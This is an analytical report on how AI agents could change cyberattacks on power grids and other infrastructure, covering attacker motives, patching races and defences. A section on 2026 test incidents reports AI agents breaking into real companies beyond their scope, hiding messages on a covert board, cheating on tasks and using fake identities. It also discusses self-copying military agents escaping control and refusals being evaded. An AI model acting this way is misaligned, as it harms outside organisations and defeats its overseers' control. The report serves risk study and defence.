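Maschmeyer, a researcher at ETH Zürich, explains more generally why cyberattacks achieve less than people expect. He regards hacking as a form of subversion, in which the attacker secretly turns the victim's systems against them. Subversion is cheaper and less risky than open force, but it depends on secrecy. As he explains in Lawfare, a victim who discovers the operation can cancel passwords, fix flaws and remove malware.

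Attackers want speed, intensity and control. Maschmeyer argues that a gain in one tends to cause losses in the other two, and calls this the subversive trilemma. Speed is how quickly an operation takes effect after work on it starts. Intensity combines how severe the effects are with how many targets they reach. Control covers both the system the attackers have entered and the consequences of what they do there. Attackers who hurry have less time to study the target, so they make mistakes. If they enter more systems, somebody is more likely to notice. Keeping tight control takes time and usually means fewer targets.

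He tests the idea on five operations in Ukraine that he attributes to Russia.

| Operation | Preparation | Effect | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Computers down for up to 20 hours | Staff restored them from backups before election day |
| Electricity companies, 2015 | 19 months | Blackout of up to 6 hours | Staff switched to manual control |
| Kyiv substation, 2016 | 31 months | Blackout of 75 minutes | A technical mistake prevented the intended damage |
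| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Destroyed data in many countries | It spread far beyond Ukraine |
| BadRabbit (malware), 2017 | 12 months | Minor disruption | The attackers kept it under control, but it achieved little |

The pattern fits Maschmeyer's theory, but five operations in one conflict, four of them by the same group, are a small sample. In his assessment, only NotPetya measurably affected the balance of power. The attackers had less control over it than over the other four, and it did about $10 billion of damage. The trilemma therefore makes it hard to cause great harm precisely, but an attacker who doesn't care who gets hurt can still cause a disaster by giving up control. That approach works for erasing computers, but much less well for wrecking machinery.

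Other writers question how firm these limits are. Healey (2022) objected that Maschmeyer's low opinion of cyber operations ignored several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that such operations tend to become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent. An article in War on the Rocks accepts the trade-off but says much of the slowness of US Cyber Command, the American military's hacking force, comes from an organisation built for patient intelligence work. If that is right, a state that takes weeks to approve an operation would gain less speed from AI than a small group that can start at once.

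AI seems to help most with the trade-off between speed and control. Hackers have needed months to learn how unfamiliar systems work, and agents can now do much of that work in hours. The attackers in Kyiv failed to damage equipment because they had overlooked how its control systems handled network addresses. An agent that had read the manuals and tested the commands might have caught the mistake.

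Working faster also leaves defenders less time to notice. Suppose intruders have a 1% chance of discovery per month in each of 100 networks. The chance that they remain undiscovered in all 100 is about 0.2% if they wait six months, but about 97% if they need only a day. This comparison overstates the advantage of speed, because an agent that explores a network in hours generates much more unusual activity per day than one that takes months. Even so, speed may help attackers more than better stealth would.

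AI also weakens the link between speed and intensity, because copies of an agent can study many sites at once. The link between intensity and discovery is much stronger, because each additional network adds its own risk of an alarm, whether a person or an agent breaks into it.

AI makes the trilemma worse in one respect, because attackers have to control their agents as well as the systems they enter. Claude made up findings during the 2025 espionage campaign, and a model that Forescout tested disabled a controller by mistake. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues saw agents go beyond the scope of their tasks. The espionage campaign's operators could check Claude's work at a few important points, but nobody could closely check 100 agents attacking at once.

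### Keeping services down while people repair them

A $100 billion blackout differs from a $10 billion one mainly in how long it lasts. Agents might prolong an outage by breaking in again each time staff restore a site. RAND warns that agents may be able to exploit systems faster and more cheaply when owners have only partly fixed them or not fully dealt with an earlier break-in. Owners rushing to restore power are likely to leave some of this work unfinished.

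To keep a site out of service half the time, attackers have to disable it again as quickly as staff can restore it. Suppose staff need 6 hours, as they did in Ukraine in 2015, and an agent needs 15 hours to get back in, roughly GPT-6.2 Astra's median time on Zero Energy. The site would then be down for 6 hours in every 21, or about 29% of the time. A faster agent could keep it down for more of the time, and so could one that had hidden a second way in before the attack. But staff can shut the agent out by disconnecting the equipment and running it by hand.

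A payment system can't use this defence because it is useless when disconnected. Its owners have to reconnect it while attackers may still be looking for a way in, and without being sure that the restored records are correct. Repeated attacks by agents could therefore be more effective against payments than against power. But a bank can rebuild its systems on clean machines and limit who can connect to them, as companies do after ransomware attacks, and agents have not shown that they can keep getting back in.

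Attackers could keep crews from quickly restoring a power grid by destroying equipment. But they would need to know how the physical process works at every site, and they would have to apply that knowledge correctly before anyone disconnected the equipment.

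## Who would launch such an attack, and could one start by accident?

Skilled people can make up for much of what AI agents still lack. Governments employ most of the people with the right skills, but a government that blacked out another country would expect retaliation. Criminals and terrorists have less reason to fear retaliation, but they have fewer specialists. How much AI adds to the danger therefore depends on which of these groups it helps.

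| Attacker | Can do now | Wants | Restrained by | What AI would add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading states | Possibly a $100 billion blackout | Leverage in peace, disruption in war | Fear of retaliation | Speed and scale, with an unclear effect on risk |
| Weaker states | Interrupt small utilities | To deter or punish stronger enemies | Lack of ability, and fear of retaliation until a war starts | Skills they lack |
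| Criminal groups | Stop a company's IT for weeks | Money | Police attention, and the need for victims who can pay | More victims at once |
| Ideological attackers | Very little by computer | Publicity, revenge or social collapse | Lack of skill | Potentially the most, from a low base |

### Leading states and the fear of retaliation

GovAI argues that the most capable states may already be able to carry out a $100 billion attack on the American grid. Outside active conflict, the risk of retaliation or escalation seems to deter them. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency and Cyber Command, told Axios that the United States would respond to a direct attack, and not necessarily only in cyberspace. Better hacking tools don't remove the threat of retaliation, so GovAI thinks it is unclear what effect giving them to these states would have.

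To see why, suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a war in which such a state attacks the grid, and the attack has a 50% chance of succeeding. The yearly risk of a successful attack is then 1%. If AI raises the chance of success to 80%, the risk rises to 1.6%. But if leaders also become more cautious because their enemies have the same tools, and the chance of war falls to 1.25%, the risk is back at 1%. If they become bolder, the risk could rise well above 1.6%. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) gives a reason to expect the worse outcome: fully automated attacks would be more useful for military aims, such as supporting an invasion, and would leave people less able to de-escalate.

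AI could also weaken deterrence by giving more groups the ability to attack. As long as only a few states can black out a region, the victim has a short list of suspects. That list grows as more groups gain the ability, and a government that isn't sure who attacked it will hesitate to retaliate with force.

### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon, a hacking group sponsored by the Chinese state, is the best test of GovAI's argument. In *Major Cyber Incident*, Bamber and Shelley (2026) report that from mid-2021 onwards the group broke into infrastructure organisations on the US mainland and Guam, an American island with large military bases. The victims included utilities, transport and communications companies. In May 2023 Microsoft concluded, with medium confidence, that the group was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. Bamber and Shelley say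 the group's purpose was to be ready to disrupt vital services in a conflict over Taiwan.

The FBI removed Volt Typhoon's malware from hundreds of hijacked routers around the start of 2024, but the group built another network. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the group used a rapidly changing series of hacked devices to get into hundreds of critical infrastructure networks. *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the operation had lasted three years and cites sources who say it also affected utilities and Energy Department facilities.

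Volt Typhoon therefore shows that a state can get into infrastructure networks on the scale that a $100 billion attack would require, and keep trying for years after its victims know about it. Discovery is less final for a state than for a group that has only one chance. But there is no public evidence that Volt Typhoon has prepared working attacks on the equipment of hundreds of plants, so the capacity that GovAI describes is plausible but unproven.

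The evidence about restraint is also ambiguous. The group has had access for five years without causing a known blackout. Fear of retaliation could explain this, but China may instead be saving its access for a war, or may be unable to cause a large blackout. AI that increased China's ability to attack would help it much only in the last case.

*The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 report by Ferren, Segal and Doshi for the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that the United States lacks a credible deterrent against Chinese hacking. This claim and GovAI's could both be true, because American threats could fail to prevent break-ins and still prevent blackouts. Ferren and colleagues think China wants leverage in peacetime as well as disruption in a conflict, and leverage only works if the other side knows about the threat. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had hinted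 to American officials at a meeting in Geneva that the intrusions were a response to US support for Taiwan.

### How far other states have gone

Iran's situation in 2026 was different because it was already at war with the United States and had less to lose by attacking. Hackers whom officials and experts link to Iran interfered with American water systems and reportedly shut down a British power plant for four days. The Washington Free Beacon opinion piece *A Cyberattack That Will Live in Infamy* points out that the attacks reached countries that were not fighting, and that the British plant seems to have been minor. If the attribution is right, a state at war may not confine its attacks to its enemy.

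The small amount of damage suggests that Iran had limited ability, so better AI would probably add more to Iran's capabilities than to China's. A weaker state that expects to lose a war also has less reason to worry about the consequences.

Fear of retaliation did not prevent the destructive attack on energy sites in Poland, a NATO member at peace, in December 2025. The attackers used the network of a group that Western governments link to Russia's security service, the FSB. No customer lost power. In peacetime, deterrence may do more to limit the damage states are willing to risk than to prevent attacks. That would make an attack causing $10 billion in damage easier to imagine than one causing $100 billion, for political as well as technical reasons. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, told Axios that an attack on an unprecedented scale was "assured", and named Russia as a possible culprit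 because it was "more desperate" than China.

### Why criminals prefer payment

Criminals have little to gain from a catastrophe. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* models a small criminal syndicate that has about $1 million in resources and seeks an average ransom of about the same amount. A company that has gone out of business can't pay a ransom, and victims are more likely to pay criminals who are known for restoring data. Criminals who cause a national emergency also attract far more attention than they want. After the Colonial Pipeline shutdown, the group responsible said its goal was to make money, not to create problems for society. US authorities recovered about half of the ransom, and the group disbanded.

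Criminals still cause wide disruption, because the ransom they collect has little to do with the losses they cause everyone else. In February 2024, a gang encrypted systems at Change Healthcare, which processes insurance claims for much of the American health system. Its parent company paid a $22 million ransom, but the attack still cost the company about $3 billion, and pharmacies and hospitals had trouble getting paid for weeks. Criminals also can't reliably undo the damage. A gang that encrypted the Irish health service's computers in 2021 handed over the decryption key for free within a week, but the service still needed about four months to recover.

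The makers of the 2017 WannaCry worm, whom the US and British governments identified as North Korean, demanded $300 per computer and earned only around $140,000. The worm did about $4 billion of damage and led British hospitals to cancel some 19,000 appointments. A criminal group seeking many small payments could likewise cause a disaster if its program spread further than intended.

AI agents let criminals attack more victims with the same staff. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a suspected profit-seeking attacker who built a system of agents from a coding chatbot and written instructions, then stole thousands of login credentials in under six hours. The agents fixed their own technical problems without an operator. The more victims criminals attack, the more likely it is that at least one victim supplies something essential, whether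 or not the criminals know it.

### Attackers who want the damage itself

Some ideological attackers would welcome a catastrophe. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) suggests that small non-state groups may be more willing than states to attack infrastructure, because they are hard to hold accountable or retaliate against. CSIS thinks AI may bring large-scale attacks within reach of terrorist groups and individuals.

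Terrorists and criminals have so far lacked the skills for such an attack, although Knake's 2017 memorandum for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Cyberattack on the US power grid*, does not rule out cyberattacks by either group. People who want to cut off electricity also have simpler methods. In December 2022, gunfire at two substations in North Carolina left about 45,000 customers without power, some of them for several days. Such attacks need little training and remain rare, which suggests that few people want to carry them out. However, someone with a rifle can disable only one substation at a time, which isn't enough to cause a catastrophe. If AI let attackers black out a whole region, even a handful of willing people would matter.

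Johansmeyer found no significant unrest in past blackouts, but notes a widespread belief that cyberattacks could provoke it. Attackers who believe this might try, though the result might disappoint them.

### Agents that attacked real organisations during tests

In 2026, several AI developers disclosed that agents had broken into real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. All the incidents happened during cybersecurity tests, with some or all of the usual safeguards switched off.

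OpenAI's incident was the most elaborate. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other and the internet began leaving messages on an internal server in May. In early July their activity overloaded the server. OpenAI rebuilt it without understanding what the messages meant, and by 8 July the agents had set up another message board. They found previously unknown flaws, reached the internet and ran commands on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

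The agents were looking for ways to pass a hacking test. Of the tasks they discussed on the message board, 93% had never been solved by any OpenAI model. They divided up the work, asked each other for help and sometimes waited for another agent's permission, but they also got in each other's way. This is better evidence than the published laboratory tests that agents can organise a large operation, although this one targeted a few technology companies and didn't require striking many places at once. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, told Scientific American that the agent had "not gone rogue" but had cheated on the task it was given.

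The intrusions by Anthropic's and Meta's models began with configuration errors that left the models connected to the internet, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude had to break into a fictional company and was told that it had no internet access. One model found a real company with the same name as its target and attacked that. Another published malicious software that 15 real systems installed. A third scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped when it recognised that the company was real. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task.

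At first Anthropic considered these incidents mainly operational failures, but in September it called the behaviour misaligned, because the models had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Even the model that stopped may have done so by luck, because it usually continued when researchers reran it from points in the same incident. In a simulated version of the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

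*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May by guessing passwords or using ones it found in public, and stopped when it identified the companies as real. Meta told Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, that its model had behaved similarly, but gave few other details. Irregular ran the tests behind the incidents at Google and Meta and at least three of those at Anthropic, so these incidents are weaker evidence of how often agents stray than a similar number of independent cases would be.

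AISI's *Incident Report* describes the same kind of behaviour in the institute's own tests in July. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, for a total of 19 actions. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by using fake identities to persuade the volunteer who maintained it, but the maintainer refused.

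AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not escape. Some had instructions that wrongly made the task look impossible, but others strayed even though they had what they needed to solve it properly. One agent also left messages that later ones found and used, so the runs were not independent.

None of the published accounts describes an interruption to power, water, payments or another essential service, or access to industrial equipment. AISI found no real-world harm, and OpenAI says the Hugging Face incident did not affect its customers' data or its products. But agents took victims' passwords and private data, and one of Anthropic's models deleted records. The clearest accidental outage was on an internal OpenAI server.

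A similar mistake could lead an agent to break into a utility, especially if it scanned thousands of targets to find one it could enter. The agent might then disable equipment by accident, as a model in Forescout's laboratory did. But these agents were looking for one piece of information from one place. Their task didn't require them to break into a hundred power companies or obstruct repair crews, so such an accident would most likely cause only a local outage.

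### Military agents that copy themselves

Dubber and Lazar describe how an accident could become much larger. They argue that states have two reasons to build fully autonomous agents that attack infrastructure. The first is to coerce or deter a stronger enemy by threatening its electricity, fuel and water. The second is to retaliate automatically if an attack destroys the state's government or cuts it off from its networks. They call this a "cyber dead hand", after the idea of a nuclear arsenal that fires without human orders. It would appeal most to smaller powers that can't afford nuclear weapons. Fear of falling behind would push states to deploy such agents before testing them properly.

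A robot weapon that escapes control eventually runs out of fuel and ammunition, but an AI agent could keep running by copying itself to other computers, or by spreading pieces of itself across many machines and keeping spares. Defenders would have to find every copy, and could never be sure they had found them all. Because its makers designed it to attack infrastructure, the agent might keep doing so after they lost control of it.

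Dubber and Lazar consider the objection that copying such large programs would create conspicuous traffic. They reply that thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from large companies without anyone noticing in time, and that an agent could install complete copies only where there was spare computing power. They doubt that an international ban would work, since nobody could verify compliance and stolen software spreads quickly.

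| Premise | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| States prepare attacks on infrastructure | Strong, from Volt Typhoon and the attacks in Ukraine |
| States let agents run such attacks without people | None in public; in the 2025 espionage campaign, people still made the main decisions |
| Agents exceed their instructions | Strong for hacking tests, little for ordinary or military use |
| Agents can work unnoticed for weeks | Some, from OpenAI's internal network |
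| Agents copy themselves and keep running elsewhere | None from the incidents of 2026 |
| Defenders could not remove the copies | Untested |

The incidents of 2026 support the premises about control much better than those about survival. Anthropic says that Claude did not copy itself elsewhere in any of the company's first three incidents. OpenAI responded to its own by stopping test runs and locking away the model chiefly responsible, which it could do because it controlled the computers the model ran on. A military agent that depends on its owner's computers could be stopped the same way, unless its owner had also lost control of those computers.

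Running a large AI model on other people's computers is harder than breaking into them. The largest models need racks of expensive chips, and most of the billions of devices on the internet have nothing comparable. Splitting a model among smaller machines makes it slow, because every new token has to pass through all the pieces in turn. With 50 pieces and 50 milliseconds per handover, one token would take 2.5 seconds and a million tokens about 29 days. Adding machines would allow more agents to run at once but wouldn't speed up any of them.

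Dubber and Lazar acknowledge the problem and expect well-funded states to solve it within a few years. They may be right, since smaller models keep improving and data centres contain plenty of suitable chips. Slowness also matters less to an agent that only has to keep running than to one that has to work faster than repair crews. For now, though, a copy in a data centre would use hardware that somebody else is paying for and would want back.

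### Losing control inside a utility

Nakasone told Axios that a state which has broken into systems critical to food or water supplies could accidentally cause an outage if it lost control of an AI agent there. The agent would not have to copy itself or pursue goals of its own. Volt Typhoon shows that states have this kind of access, and the tests show that agents can break things or ignore the limits of a task. But there is no evidence that any state has released an agent inside a foreign utility.

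One such mistake would probably affect a single water system for a few hours or days. A state that used copies of the same agent at many utilities could make the same mistake at all of them, but operators would still have their manual controls and saved programs.

The victim's response could do more harm than the outage. The former officials and other experts whom Axios interviewed tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a deliberate attack. Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director, worried that AI would both carry out attacks and detect them, and that leaders would put too much confidence in its output. The fear of retaliation that discourages deliberate attacks can't prevent accidental ones. The state responsible could explain that the attack was an accident, but it would have to admit that it had broken into another country's water supply, and the victim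 would have little reason to believe that the harm was unintended.

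## Can defenders keep up?

Attackers can use a software flaw only until the affected system's owners remove it. Someone has to find the flaw, the software's maintainers have to write a fix, called a patch, and then everyone who runs the software has to install it. AI can greatly speed up finding flaws and writing patches, but a power station may have to wait until its machinery next stops before it can install them.

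Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. On 17 July 2026, the maintainers of WordPress, the software behind a large share of the world's websites, released an emergency patch for a weakness that let strangers take over a site without a password. In *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (UT Austin, 2026), Jong reports that attackers were exploiting the weakness about 90 minutes after the release, and that the security company Patchstack blocked more than 65,000 attempts over the next few days.

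Attackers sometimes start trying to exploit a flaw long before a patch is released. webhosting.today's *The cPanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (2026) describes a flaw in cPanel, which hosting companies use to manage websites. One hosting company saw attempts to exploit it on 23 February, about 64 days before the public warning, though this date doesn't fully match other public statements.

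### Why industrial systems lose time

Plant owners can rarely interrupt operations to install a patch. Suppose software maintainers need 60 days to write and distribute a patch, and a plant stops for maintenance once a year. The plant's next stop is then another six months away on average, so the patch is installed after about eight months in total. If AI cut the 60 days to 10, the total would still be more than six months.

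Faster discovery can make things worse for such a plant. If researchers publish 20 flaws a year that affect its equipment, and each stays open for six months, about 10 published flaws are open at any time. If AI triples the rate of discovery, the number rises to 30. The flaws already existed, but publication lets attackers read about them. Some equipment never gets a patch because the manufacturer no longer supports it.

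Owners also have to know which of their devices have flaws. According to *AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis* (2026), checking everything by hand is impractical on an industrial network with hundreds or thousands of devices. The paper proposes AI tools that combine known flaws with a map of the network to find the most likely attack routes, so owners can fix the most important weaknesses first. The paper tests them on a reconstruction of the 2015 attack in Ukraine.

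Small utilities may have nobody to do this work. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and more than nine in ten serve fewer than 10,000 people. Hackers attacked more than 100 American water facilities in July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI is assisting cyberattacks*. In September the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, began a 100-day project on what it calls "cyber-poor" operators of services that keep people alive. It will present its recommendations on 9 December, according to its *100 Days Later* (2026).

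An attack on one small water system would cause a local emergency, so small water utilities matter less to the risk of catastrophe than large power companies do. They would matter more if many used the same equipment and an attacker could disable all of it at once.

### The PHP alarm of October 2026

The largest test of the patching race so far involved PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. Researchers had noticed several bugs in PHP in 2024, but the maintainers left them unfixed because nobody could exploit them, according to Whittaker (2026) in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*. In 2026, the security firm Calif used AI to develop working exploits for two of these bugs, together known as PHP2Shell. Calif did this during an August audit that OpenAI paid for, according to Riley (2026) in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches,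 Amazon says*.

The maintainers spent about two months preparing. They quietly sent patches to the biggest hosting companies first and planned to release them to everyone on 21 October. Details leaked shortly before the release. Amazon's decoy servers had recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws as early as 17 October, and Amazon doesn't know how the attacker learned of them.

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, counted thousands of attempts to exploit PHP2Shell in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it and millions by the end of the day. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that some Japanese banks and airlines took services offline as a precaution.

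Very few of these attempts seem to have worked. The day after the release, German, Dutch and Japanese officials said they had not seen one succeed. A company that protects more than five million WordPress sites had no confirmed break-in either. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that by 26 October a researcher had recorded 35 successful attacks on decoy servers, but he had set them up to be easy to exploit. It also reports that Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, had withdrawn its claim that attackers had used PHP2Shell against a European government agency.

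Two days later, Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls in four countries. The breach was serious, but its scale was that of espionage against chosen targets. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, wrote in November that the exploit "ravages servers", which goes well beyond what the other accounts support. Because no mass exploitation has been reported, some people have wondered whether the alarm was justified. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, still considered the question open in December.

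Defenders had prepared well, but they were also lucky. Whittaker credits the secrecy with getting patches to the largest hosts in time, and says the flaws were hard enough to exploit that most attackers were held back. The vice-president of Germany's cyber agency said his staff had expected attackers to move much faster. The security analyst Sanabria said the exploits published by 26 October did not work. Skilled teams could build working ones, however. One start-up said it had built an exploit in less than a day, and the security firm Trail of Bits has withheld one that it says works reliably on ordinary servers. If the flaws had been as easy to exploit as the one in WordPress, the early leak could have been disastrous.

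Some systems remain vulnerable even after a patch is released. Arghire (2026) notes in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that many servers run outdated versions of PHP, and according to Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*, the oldest versions will get no official patch. Sanabria adds that PHP is built into many old routers and office appliances, which he considers low-risk as long as strangers can't reach them over the network. Similarly, owners of old industrial equipment can't always fix a flaw, but they can often limit who can connect to the equipment.

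Amazon concluded that companies should patch critical flaws on internet-facing systems within hours, instead of the usual 7 or 30 days. That is feasible for web hosts but not for a plant that shuts down only once a year.

### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

The best argument that AI favours defenders is that they can search for flaws first. A software company has its own source code and can set agents to check it before releasing a program. One patch then protects every customer, and attackers are left with the flaws the company missed. If patches introduce few new flaws, repeated searches should make a program steadily harder to attack.

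The WordPress flaws show how cheap such a search can be. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT*, an AI model found the flaws and built an exploit in just over ten hours, for about $25. Brokers reportedly offer up to $500,000 for an exploit of this kind. Either the maintainers or a criminal could have run the same search for that price. Companies can always search new code first, but attackers may be the first to search the enormous amount of old code already in use.

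*Tipping the Scales*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that AI may favour attackers because of its running costs. Older automated tools needed little computing power, but the most capable AI needs a great deal and gets better results when it runs for longer. Defenders may be unable to afford the best AI across their whole attack surface (all the places an intruder could try to get in), while an attacker can spend the same money on one part of it.

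Suppose a thorough search of one system costs $10,000 and a power company has 1,000 systems. The company would have to spend $10 million to search them all, and do so again whenever a much better model appeared, while an attacker could search a single system for $10,000. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that an attacker's money also limits what AI can do for them, because agents do better with larger token budgets.

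CNAS's argument is weaker for software that many companies share, because its maker can pay for one search for flaws that protects all of them. It is stronger for things that differ between sites, such as passwords, settings and connections between networks, because no supplier can check those for everyone. AI agents in laboratory tests have often got in through them.

Attackers can also profit when most of their attempts fail, as *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues. At $100 per attempt and a 1% success rate, each successful break-in costs $10,000 on average, a small fraction of a $1 million ransom. This reasoning applies better to criminals who will accept any victim than to attackers who need to break into particular power companies.

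The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Researchers reported the PHP and WordPress flaws before any known attack, which suggests defenders can keep up, but attackers reached the cPanel flaw first. The rise in disclosed flaws after Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview could help or hurt defenders, because attackers can no longer use those flaws in secret but each one is another patch to install. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, warns that downloads of free AI hacking tools have passed 21 million, but security staff use such tools too.

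US Energy Department officials say AI is helping them find weaknesses in the power grid and model how critical systems depend on one another (Federal News Network, *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations*, 2026). A senior official at the department also told McDonnell (*US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*, 2026) that the grid is growing to supply AI data centres, which gives attackers more targets.

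AI probably favours companies that can update their software centrally, at least once they have found and fixed the flaws in their old code. For industrial equipment, AI will probably favour attackers for some years, because owners install patches much more slowly than AI agents find flaws.

### How much time does restricted release buy?

AI developers can give defenders a head start by controlling who uses their best models. Anthropic did so in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which offered more than 150 companies and the US government free use of Mythos Preview. Participants could fix flaws in their own products before others had a model that could find them. CSIS wants this kind of early access to become standard practice. Small utilities also benefit if their suppliers take part and the utilities install the patches.

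CSIS also criticises Anthropic for not publishing most of the flaws the model found, because this leaves other organisations exposed to them. But publishing a flaw before a patch exists would help attackers more than most owners, who can't fix software they didn't write. Telling the maintainers privately, as Calif did with PHP, avoids much of this problem.

The strictest form of restricted release is vetted access, in which a developer checks who its customers are and what they intend to do. Developers also monitor how people use their models and train the models to refuse dangerous requests. In June, Anthropic publicly released a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

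Refusals and monitoring both have weaknesses. The spies who used Claude in 2025 got around its refusals, and monitoring exposed them only after they had broken into a few organisations. Strict refusals also hinder legitimate security testers, whose requests can look just like an attacker's. Vetting users handles this better, but a small water company may never apply to be vetted.

None of these safeguards works on open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can run it unmonitored and retrain it not to refuse. AISI estimates that open-weight models lag frontier models by 4 to 7 months. If that holds for Mythos Preview, attackers would have gained an open-weight equivalent between August and November 2026. For some tasks there may be no lag, since an open-weight model beat three frontier models in Frenos's tests of attack planning. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* predicts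 that malicious actors will have frontier models soon.

A head start of a few months is very useful to a web host but much less useful to a power plant. If maintainers need two months to find and patch the flaws, about as long as the PHP maintainers took, a head start of four to seven months leaves plant owners two to five months to install the patches. If each plant stops for maintenance once a year, and these stops are spread evenly over the year, only 17 to 42% of plants would have one in that period.

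Restricted release therefore can't protect most industrial equipment through patching alone. It can still protect the office networks through which attackers usually reach that equipment, and it delays access to the best tools for people with little skill.

### Measures that still work after a break-in

Some defences can help even when attackers exploit a vulnerability before defenders patch it. They limit what intruders can do once inside, or shorten any outage the intruders cause.

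Separating the office network (IT) from the industrial one (OT) makes it harder for an attacker to cross from the first to the second. Ordinary firewalls may not be enough, since the AI models in Booz Allen's laboratory often found a way around them. Some plants use a one-way link, hardware that lets readings out but physically can't carry commands in. But this rules out remote control, which a company with thousands of scattered solar farms depends on.

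Ukrainian utilities ended the 2015 blackout within hours by operating equipment by hand. This works however the attackers got in, provided the utility still has enough people who know how to do it. Utilities that automate their substations tend to lose those people. They can slow this loss by having staff run some equipment by hand every few months, which costs little compared with a long outage.

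Spare equipment matters most if attackers destroy something. Controllers and communication devices are fairly cheap, and a plant that keeps replacements and saved copies of their programs can undo the kind of damage seen in Ukraine and Poland. A national stockpile of large transformers needs public money and years of planning. But it would also help after storms, accidents or missile attacks, so its value doesn't depend on whether AI agents can ever break a transformer.

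Practice makes recovery faster, but few utilities have practiced restarting a grid under attack. In 2018, the US Defense Department's research agency and the Energy Department had power engineers do this on a small isolated grid on Plum Island, off New York, while mock attackers tried to disrupt it. The exercise came closer to testing the last step of the attack chain, keeping a service down, than any published test of AI agents has.

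CSIS's proposals for surviving a large AI cyberattack are mainly about coordination. CISA leads the civilian response but has no clear power to direct other agencies. CSIS therefore wants a stronger lead agency and a physical operations centre where officials can work together if digital communications fail. It also wants more companies to join exercises such as Cyber Storm, which CISA holds every two years. Private companies own most American infrastructure, and the government usually can't require them to cooperate.

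Some of the industry bodies that share warnings now charge membership fees because their funding has fallen, and small utilities are the least able to pay. The government runs a free scheme, but CSIS cites a congressional report that found the scheme's value to companies uneven.

Better coordination would help crews and spare parts reach the right places, but it can't replace them. The Energy Department's models of how systems depend on one another may help, for example by showing which substations engineers must restore first to get fuel pumps and water plants working again.

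Each day without power for 100 million people costs about $14 billion, by GovAI's figures. A government could therefore justify spending heavily on recovery even if it thought an attack on that scale was unlikely. Faster recovery also makes an attack less attractive to a state that wants leverage, since threatening a region with a half-day blackout is much weaker than threatening it with a week-long one.

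### At what level of damage should safeguards start?

AI developers' safety policies set capability thresholds, such as OpenAI's Critical level, that trigger stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, acknowledges in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that these thresholds are hard to set and evaluate for hacking. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) collects attempts to quantify them, and the companies have measured quite different things.

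| Developer | Quantity used in its policy |
|---|---|
| Magic | Attacks become ten times cheaper |
| Meta | Flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find |
| OpenAI (2023 draft, since dropped) | Operators become more than twice as productive |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage |

GovAI suggests that power grid attacks causing $10 billion of damage may be a more useful threshold than those causing $100 billion. A $100 billion attack takes so many skills and targets that no single test could show a model had made it possible. A model that enabled unskilled attackers to carry one out would probably also pose worse dangers in other fields. GovAI still finds the $100 billion scenario useful for thinking about smaller attacks.

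Past attacks also support the lower figure, since NotPetya did about that much damage and no attack has come close to $100 billion. John Halstead, a researcher at GovAI, is fairly relaxed about the risk partly because of this record, according to Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*.

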